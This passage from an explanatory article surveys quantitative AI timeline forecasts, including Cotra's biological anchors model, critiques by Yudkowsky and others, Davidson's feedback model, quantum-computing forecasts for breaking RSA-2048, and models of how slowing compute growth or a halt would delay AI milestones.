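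The table lists Cotra's medians and weights for the six anchors. The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that none of them is enough. Since better algorithms lower the requirements, each anchor also has a halving time and a limit on the total improvement by 2100. The last column shows when a developer could afford each median, according to a simplified version of the model explained below.

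| Anchor | Operations, 2020 methods | Weight | Halving time (years) | Limit (OOM) | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 | 2 | 2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 | 2 | 2038 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 | 3 | 2045 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 | 3 | 2045 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 | 4 | 2063 |
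| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 | 5 | 2078 |

The halving times are based on little evidence. Cotra's main source found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model.

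### From compute to a date

According to Astral Codex Ten, a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10^24 operations.

Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every 2.5 years after that. Cotra's reasoning, quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, was that the largest technology companies had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for a promising enough project. The final training run would take only part of the budget, so Cotra expected a company to be willing to spend about $100 billion on one by 2040. Cotra capped long-run spending at 1% of the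 largest national economy, which was assumed to grow 3% a year. The cap was based on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US output, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6%, each spread over several years.

The model multiplies spending by operations per dollar to get the affordable compute in each year. After adjusting for better algorithms, it adds up the probabilities of all compute requirements at or below that amount. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the total is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In 2020, Cotra's overall median was 2050, and the model's median was about 2052.

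The dates in the table come from applying T = D/g to each anchor's median, assuming growth continues at Cotra's rates until it reaches a limit and then stops abruptly. For the medium-horizon anchor, affordable compute in 2025 is $1 billion times 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 operations, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude below the median. Hardware and spending each contribute 0.12 orders of magnitude per year and algorithms contribute 0.15, for a total of 0.39, so closing the gap takes 20 years. Anchors with 65% of the weight have affordable medians by 2045, but the total probability is still below 50% then because each anchor is a wide distribution with half its probability above the median.

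The probabilities are for when a developer could pay for the training run, not when anyone will carry it out. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra thought transformative AI was more likely to emerge from many interacting systems than from a single run. Cotra first treated the single run as an upper bound on the time required, then found reasons it might be a lower bound, and settled on it as a central estimate.

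### Why the spending cap slows later steps

In the simplified version, spending on one training run reaches 1% of US output, about $470 billion, in 2047. Spending growth then falls from 32% a year to 3%. Algorithms and hardware reach their limits later, and each order of magnitude takes longer than the last. The table follows the evolution anchor.

| Period | What still grows | OOM per year | Years per OOM |
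|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2047 | Hardware, algorithms, spending at 32% a year | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 2047–2058 | Hardware, algorithms, spending at 3% a year | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 2058–2078 | Hardware, spending at 3% a year | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| After 2078 | Spending at 3% a year | 0.013 | 78 |

The first 8.7 orders of magnitude take 22 years and the remaining 5.7 take 30. Without the spending cap, compute would reach the evolution anchor in 2064 rather than 2078 and the long-horizon anchor in 2056 rather than 2063. The other four anchors would not move, because their medians become affordable before spending reaches the cap. But a single training run in 2064 would then cost $50 trillion, almost two-thirds of projected US output.

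The cap therefore has little effect on the median forecast but a large effect on the late end of the distribution. Raising the requirement from 10^41 to 10^42 would add about 74 years to the wait, because almost all of that tenfold increase would have to be covered after hardware had reached its limit.

### How far other inputs move the median

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions alongside the best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

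Astral Codex Ten reweighted the anchors and cut the spending cap to 0.1% of output and economic growth to 2%. It also assumed that hardware prices halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and that algorithmic requirements halve every 1.5 years. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. The small shift doesn't show that the forecast is robust, because some of the changes offset one another. Before any limit applies, the faster algorithmic progress more than makes up for the slower fall in hardware prices.

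The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test. From June to October 2022, it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model without changing the anchors or their weights.

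| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of hardware price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of algorithmic requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Resulting probability by 2050** | **46%** | **20%** |
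| **Resulting median** | **2050** | **About 2090** |

By 2022 Cotra had raised the estimate of operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18 and moved the overall median to 2040. Replacing the superforecasters' medians with the ends of their 90% ranges gave dates from about 2065 to beyond 2100. The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most aggressive inputs raised the probability of reaching the milestone by 2050 to 51%, above Cotra's figure.

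Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending mattered most, followed by the halving time of hardware prices. The simplified version gives the same order. Changing only the spending growth delays the medium-horizon anchor from 2045 to 2056, and changing only the hardware growth delays it to 2054. Changing only the two starting levels, which together make affordable compute in 2025 about 16 times lower, delays it to 2050. Making all the changes together delays it to 2081, 11 years later than the sum of the separate delays would give, because a lower starting level causes a longer delay when growth is slow.

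The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress has no effect on this date. Algorithms can reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most three orders of magnitude, and they reach that limit long before 2081 with either halving time. Hadshar also tried a longer halving time of 2.72 years, to allow for the difference between image classification and general AI, but the results barely changed because of the same limit.

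Part of the disagreement came from the questions. Tournament forecasters were asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra assumed large companies pay a half to a third of it. Forecasters with low spending estimates tended to multiply current costs by a modest factor, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford. Some teams used outdated price data. The algorithm question covered only one image-classification task up to 2030, and the institute then extended the forecasts to 2100.

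The superforecasters also did not believe the 2090 date themselves. The tournament never asked them how much compute transformative AI would require, and Hadshar doubts they would have accepted Cotra's assumptions. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance by 2070. When a survey asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, although the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output grew more than 15%. Substituting their inputs shows how much the model's median date depends on growth rates, for one particular distribution of thresholds. A lower distribution would change the result just as much. In the simplified version, reducing the medium-horizon requirement by four orders of magnitude brings Cotra's date forward from 2045 to 2035.

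### Moore's law and the distant anchors

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford even an absurd procedure such as re-running evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that a model can still be useful by calculating a date from them.

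The objection matters much more for some anchors than for others. If hardware prices stopped falling in 2025 and Cotra's other assumptions held, the short-horizon anchor would become affordable in 2045 instead of 2038. The medium-horizon anchor would move from 2045 to the 2210s, because algorithms and spending would reach their limits about two orders of magnitude short of it. So Nostalgebraist is right about the median and the late end of the distribution, but much less right about early arrival.

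Slower progress also weakens the claim that computers will pass even the highest anchor this century. Matthew Barnett expected prices to halve every three to four years. If they halve every 3.5 years, the evolution anchor becomes affordable in 2096, and if they halve every four years, it becomes affordable only after 2100.

A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* added that cheaper chips depend on increasingly expensive factories. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, and the cost was doubling about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole of world output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Even so, the trend would have to end once nobody could afford a new factory. Cotra capped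 spending on training runs but not the investment needed to lower hardware prices, except through the distant limit on operations per dollar.

### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Yudkowsky noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in entirely different ways, and they may use computation just as differently. If so, the brain's operation count is a poor guide to how much computation an AI system needs.

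Yudkowsky also doubted that a halving time could represent changes of method. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods could then have matched the AI systems of 2021 with 50 times the compute those systems used, which Yudkowsky considered plainly false.

In comments collected by Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, gave an example from chess that supports both sides. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware contributed more by that measure. But old algorithms cannot reach modern strength however much computation they get, so software looks far more important by the standard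 of 2015 performance. A halving time measured at an old level of performance, as Cotra's was, is therefore weak evidence about levels that the old methods could never reach.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the focus on compute by pointing out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He also argued that researchers tend to find methods that exploit new hardware once they can experiment with it. If so, compute can predict progress even though the methods keep changing. The argument assumes that researchers will keep finding such methods quickly, which their past success supports but doesn't guarantee.

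These criticisms mainly widen the range of possible dates. Yudkowsky went further and argued that the forecast was too late, because people would keep looking for better methods and might find one long before the current approach succeeded. But a new method could also need more compute, and Moravec's forecast had been too early. Yudkowsky answered that better methods would make training less like evolution and more like a childhood, which takes far less computation. His answer relies on the kind of biological comparison that the rest of his essay rejects.

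Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's model put it 32 years away. Astral Codex Ten reports that when Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, the law described them poorly unless he left out predictions beyond 2100. Even a perfect fit would only be a reason to suspect bias.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with critics about most of the method's specific weaknesses. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. One version of the argument is that if researchers find methods at least as good as biology's, they will match the brain by the time they have as much compute as biology used. This gives only a latest date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that, as of 2026, no change of method had overturned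 the approach, and progress had remained smooth enough to measure in effective compute.

### Fixed rates instead of distributions

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model overconfident because it treats hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency "as static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Barnett had raised the same objection but expected later dates, while Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and earlier dates. An update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* puts his median for human-level AI at 2030 or earlier.

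*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input if the rates had been distributions. The limits would have needed distributions too, because an analyst who varied only the halving time would have wrongly concluded that algorithmic progress hardly matters. If algorithmic requirements halve every year instead of every two, the simplified version still dates the medium-horizon anchor to 2045, because algorithmic progress reaches its limit of three orders of magnitude by then at either rate. Without the limit, the faster rate gives 2040.

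Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* accounts for uncertainty in both the growth rate of compute and the year rapid growth ends. It draws both from distributions to simulate 10,000 paths for the compute of the largest training run. Its central projection for 2025 was 10^25.9 operations, less than the median requirement under any of Cotra's anchors.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model assumes that AI has no effect on the growth of its own inputs until it crosses the threshold. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model without this assumption. In his model, AI systems take over a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises. This speeds up hardware research, algorithmic research and the wider economy, and faster economic growth leaves more money to invest in the next training run. Davidson tracked the period from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive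 tasks to AI that can perform all of them.

A simple calculation shows why most of the acceleration comes late. If AI performs a share f of research tasks at negligible cost, and researchers move to the remaining tasks, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

The factor is only 1.25 at f = 20%, but it reaches 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The real gain is smaller if research also needs something AI labour cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments. Each further improvement may also be harder to find.

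The feedback makes the last orders of magnitude pass faster than the earlier ones, the opposite of the spending cap's effect. Suppose four orders of magnitude separate 20% automation from full automation. At Cotra's rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude per year, they take 10.2 years. If each order of magnitude raises the growth rate by half, they take 2.6, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.8 years, or 6.2 in total. The feedback hardly changes the time it takes to reach 20% automation.

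According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the new term moved the median from 2053 to 2043, cutting the wait, counted from 2020, by almost a third. A later re-run of the model with measured growth rates moved the date even earlier.

### Other ways to set the threshold

Several later models kept Cotra's method but dropped its comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to estimate an upper limit on the compute that transformative AI requires, and combines it with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms. With its default inputs, the model gives a median arrival date of 2036 and a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent the views of Epoch AI's staff.

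The AI Futures Project's forecasters start with the METR time horizon at which they think AI could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that their model converts this horizon into a requirement for effective compute. Forecasters can update this kind of threshold whenever METR tests a new system, unlike one based on the brain.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, finds that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. It recommends that independent analysts test the models' core assumptions and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as other fields do with influential models.

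### Quantum computers and RSA-2048

The same method can be used to estimate when quantum computers could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a 617-digit number. A large enough quantum computer could find them, but its basic units, qubits, make frequent errors, so engineers must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one.

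Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, collected data on existing machines and combined the number of qubits and their error rates into an index of logical qubits. Assuming that exponential progress in both would continue, they estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039, so 2039 is not their median forecast.

The threshold has since fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney published a method that needs fewer than a million qubits and less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware's error rate and speed. This cuts the number of qubits at least 20-fold, or by 4.3 doublings, so the milestone arrives at least 4.3 years earlier if the number of qubits in the largest machine doubles every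 year, and at least 8.6 years earlier if it doubles every two years.

A forecaster cannot simply subtract these years from 2039, because Sevilla and Riedel's index counts logical qubits, and part of Gidney's saving comes from fitting more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. Gidney's method also lowers the threshold substantially only if the constraint is the size of the machine. If the constraint is total qubit-hours, it may not lower the threshold at all, since twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours and a million qubits for a week is 168 million.

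A 2012 estimate put the requirement at a billion qubits, so estimates fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, halving every 1.3 years on average. If that pace continued and the number of qubits doubled every two years, the wait for a distant threshold would be about 40% of what hardware growth alone implies. Three estimates are too few to establish a trend, but assuming a fixed requirement is also a prediction, and it would have been wrong twice since 2012.

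## Models of a slowdown in computing growth

Limits on money, chips and electricity will eventually slow the growth of computing power for AI. Several forecasters have estimated when this will happen and how much it would delay AI milestones. Their estimates of the delay range from about a year to well over a decade, because they disagree about what will cause the slowdown, when it will begin and how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute.

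### Lead times that lengthen with scale

Lead time is the delay between deciding on an investment and being able to use what it pays for. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment would earn, so investors will expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Each stage also takes longer to build than the last, because larger projects run into constraints that take longer to overcome.

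| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

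The estimates come from individual projects, whose construction times vary widely. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years. Chip factories in the United States have typically taken about two and a half years to build, not counting permits.

Edelman and Ho summarise the table with the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table roughly supports this. Lead time rises by four years between buying chips, at about $170 million (the middle of the range), and building a new chip factory, at $300 billion. These costs are 3.2 orders of magnitude apart, so lead time rises by 1.2 years per order of magnitude.

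Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. If growth stayed at 2.2x (0.34 orders of magnitude) a year, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in 5.3 years, in late 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 without longer lead times and around 2035 with them.

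The five-year delay does not follow directly from the rule. Under the rule, a trillion-dollar cluster has a lead time only 1.8 years longer than a $15 billion one. Edelman and Ho say the extra lead times "accumulate" but give no formula. The length of the delay depends on how often investors stop to wait for returns.

| Assumption | Delay (years) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last project's extra lead time counts | 1.8 | 2032 |
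| Investors wait after each tenfold increase | 2.6 | 2033 |
| Investors wait after each 2.2-fold increase | 4.0 to 5.8 | 2034 to 2036 |

In the last row, each round of investment covers what used to be one year's growth and takes 0.34 years longer than the round before. The row gives a range because the first round may or may not already take longer than a year. Only this reading reproduces the published date, so the forecast assumes that companies expand in small steps and wait for each step to pay off.

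Long lead times alone do not slow growth, because a company confident of demand can order the next data centre before it finishes the last one. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that investors might learn to judge returns earlier, for example from better benchmarks, and that developers could apply for permits before they have funding. Their main rule adds a year of lead time per tenfold increase, but they also say that the figure might be four months instead of eight. Under the interpretation in which the one-year rule gives a five-year delay, eight months would give a delay of about 3.2 years and four months about 1.6 years.

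The argument applies to a company's total compute. According to Edelman and Ho, developers could still grow their training runs 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Edelman and Ho estimate when a company will own a given amount of compute, but not what its AI systems will be able to do. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two through METR's time horizons. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent, then

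growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

In their model of research, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed proportion, p, of the growth rate of compute for experiments. If a company also divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant shares, both grow at the same rate as the total. The equation becomes

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + p) × growth of research compute

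As long as γ and p stay constant, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that ten times as much training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if methods stay the same. They take p to be about 0.95. Together, these values make the time horizon's exponential growth rate 0.89 times that of research compute, so a seven-month doubling time requires research compute to grow about 3.8x a year. They find that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

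When two quantities both grow exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates is constant whether or not one causes the other, so the historical trends are weak evidence for the model. Whitfill and colleagues looked for better evidence in two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

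Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The line flattened at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained its largest Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones and so used the extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. They do not consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two model families.

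The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. Projected compute growth stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
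| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that the best models in September 2026 had time horizons of more than 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. That gap is at least 2.4 doublings, or 1.4 years at the seven-month pace. If growth fell to a third of that pace, the gap would take 4.2 years to close, so requiring 80% success would add 2.8 years to the delay, close to the three-year difference in the table.

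Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that γ falls as compute grows, and a curve that allows for this has an R-squared of 0.972. Each doubling of the time horizon would then require a larger multiple of compute than the last, just as growth in compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delays as a minimum if returns diminish. The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, however, because a more flexible curve would fit the same 30 points at least as well even if returns did not diminish.

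Including research staff in the model hardly changes the result. If algorithmic progress also depends on the number of researchers, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

A larger problem is that time horizons no longer grow at a constant rate. According to 80,000 Hours, their doubling time fell from seven months to four after 2024, although training compute did not speed up. Something besides compute must have caused this, most likely reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. At a four-month doubling time, the 50% time horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about 14 months, around the end of 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute would then come too late to delay that milestone. The model's published dates are therefore outdated,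 though it may still describe how a slowdown would affect later milestones.

### When only price-performance improves

A company's compute can grow on a flat budget because chips deliver more computation per dollar each year. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses this slower rate to estimate what happens when investors stop increasing their spending.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
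|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028, projected | Same trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, projected | Same trend | Not given | $770 billion |

The computing power of the largest system grows about 3.55x a year in this series, and its cost 2.35x. Over the six years from 2022 to 2028, computing power rises about 2,000-fold. Nesov thought a $140 billion system was barely plausible and a $770 billion one impossible unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then. If spending stops growing in 2028, only price-performance still improves, at 1.4x a year. The time for another 2,000-fold increase is

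log(2,000) / log(1.4) = 22.6 years

so compute that the old trend would have reached in 2034 arrives around 2050.

The result depends heavily on the slower growth rate. A commenter divided growth differently, expecting chip production to grow 1.3x a year and computation per chip area 1.2x, which combine to 1.56x a year and give 17 years. Nesov accepted a similar rate in the discussion, assuming that the largest budgets would keep growing 1.1x a year, and moved the date to about 2045. Lower profit margins for chip makers would help only once. Nesov calculated that eliminating them would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which saves 2.8 years.

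The slower rate could also be too high. Another participant pointed out that chip companies use sales revenue to pay for the research that makes computation cheaper. If sales stopped growing, the research budget would too. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density takes more research than the last, so 1.4x a year would then be too optimistic over 22 years.

Nesov also expected the second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because developers would run out of text. A 2028 model of an efficient modern design would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, but the usable supply is perhaps 100 trillion. Repeating text only partly helps, because models learn less each time they see it. This part of the argument has weakened since 2025. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and developers can generate new training examples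 by having models solve problems with checkable answers.

Nesov's 2026 essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* places less weight on investors and more on the machines and skilled workers needed to make chips. In this version, growth slows after about 2028, when chip makers can no longer expand yearly production so quickly, and slows again around 2032, when owners retire old chips nearly as fast as new ones arrive. For example, suppose production grows 2.5x a year through 2028 and then stays level, and owners retire chips after four years. The total in use still grows by 58% in 2029, 33% in 2030 and 18% in 2031, then stops growing in 2032.

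Nesov expects slow growth to be temporary. In the essay's scenario, AI systems become able to do most work between 2028 and 2032 but learn new skills slowly, so their first large effect is to make robots useful. If robots can then build more robots, and their industry doubles in size every year, its capacity, including for making chips, would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. This second period of rapid growth in compute would end by about 2050. Nesov gives a 50% chance that self-sustaining, rapid AI progress begins by 2032, before the second slowdown.

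### Advanced AI by about 2030, or slower progress

If growth slows around 2030, any milestone that depends on compute is unusually likely to arrive in the years before then. Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, and Rose-Hulman's slides on the essay, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), include his heading "It's this decade or bust". 80,000 Hours makes the case in more detail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

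The total compute available for AI is growing 3x a year, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The argument is that neither can continue for long, because compute for AI has grown much faster than the chip industry as a whole. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, used to devote its most advanced capacity mainly to mobile phones, but AI chips now take up about half of it. Once that share doubles, compute for AI can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

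Those factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that even at full output, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With efficiency gains of 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5x a year instead of 3x, so each further tenfold increase would take 2.7 times as long. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped expanding quickly.

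Electricity may be another limit. At current sales, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would require 40%. Research staff are also hard to increase quickly. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing its workforce tenfold every four years.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a given range, a fall in computing growth from 3x to 1.5x a year cuts the yearly chance of reaching it to 37% of its earlier level. This supports the claim that arrival becomes less likely in each later year, but not the stronger claim that AGI must arrive by 2030 or be decades away, because a threshold just out of reach in 2030 would be only a few years off at the slower pace. 80,000 Hours gives roughly 40% to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before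 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

More spending may also ease the limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, which is little compared with the revenue that AI might soon earn. But Edelman and Ho estimate that a new chip factory takes four to five years, so money committed in 2028 would add little capacity before 2032.

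### Research by AI systems and the effect of a halt

The main objection to all these forecasts is that AI systems may take over AI research and sustain progress without more chips. Forethought calls this possibility a software intelligence explosion. Soon after AI can do the work of AI researchers, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better algorithms would then make the automated researchers more capable. Using these algorithms would not require new factories, so manufacturing would not limit the pace.

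Whitfill and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that compute, not researchers' labour, is the bottleneck. The main disagreement is therefore about how much research depends on experiments. If every promising idea needs a large test run, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. But if they could choose experiments much better than people do, or learn from small ones, they would need far less compute for each discovery.

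Automation can also prevent a slowdown only if it comes early enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts 99% automation around 2032 if compute keeps growing at its current rate. Most of the slowdowns in this section start before then. The predicted date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly automation rises with effective compute, both of which are poorly known.

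The AI Futures Project has tested what its model implies for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's whole programming staff, if compute stops growing. The estimates use the inputs of one of the project's forecasters.

| Compute growth | Automated coder | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as projected | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
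| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

If compute growth stops in 2027, the remaining three years of progress take 12. About half the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, so ending their growth immediately halves the pace. Algorithmic progress, which provides the other half, then slows gradually. The forecasters estimate that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, and that growth in this compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Without it, algorithmic progress eventually falls to about 30% of its normal pace. It averages about half its normal pace over the 12 years, so effective compute grows at about a quarter of its original pace.

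The same halt two years later delays the automated coder by only about a year. Much less of the distance remains by then, and algorithmic progress has not yet had time to slow much. Whitfill and colleagues' equations show the same gradual decline. If compute for experiments stops growing when algorithmic efficiency is growing at rate g₀, the rate after t years is

g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If efficiency starts at 3x a year, so that g₀ is 1.1, its growth rate halves after 11 months when β is 1 and after 2.7 years when β is one-third. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that it would take two or three years, even if companies also stopped hiring. The same commenter thought that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not visibly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032. A forecaster who saw no change in 2030 could therefore conclude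 too early that the slowdown had no effect.

Taking compute away has a larger effect than stopping its growth. In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, progress with a tenth of the compute is about six times slower than progress with compute frozen at its full level, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because a developer with less compute can still improve its software. If a tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of q, the model gives a slowdown of approximately

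N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

For q = 2.5, progress slows by a factor of 5.0 when β is 1 and 6.3 when β is 2. If β is near zero, ideas hardly become harder to find, so only research effort matters and progress slows by a factor of 2.5. If β is very large, software can barely improve further and progress slows by the full factor of ten.

These estimates are for a lasting cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a milder policy in which companies limit research on making AI more capable to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example company, such research uses 64% of compute, so the limit cuts it by a factor of 4.3. But if the company's total compute grows 3x a year, the research has its original amount of compute again after 16 months. A one-time cut causes a delay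 of about the time growth needs to make up for it, whereas a lower growth rate adds to the delay with every further order of magnitude.

All of these delays also depend on how soon the milestone was expected without a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has since moved one forecaster's median date for the automated coder to before late 2029. With an earlier baseline, less progress would remain when a halt began in 2027, so the halt would cause a shorter delay than the nine years in the table.

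### Slowdown dates and current spending

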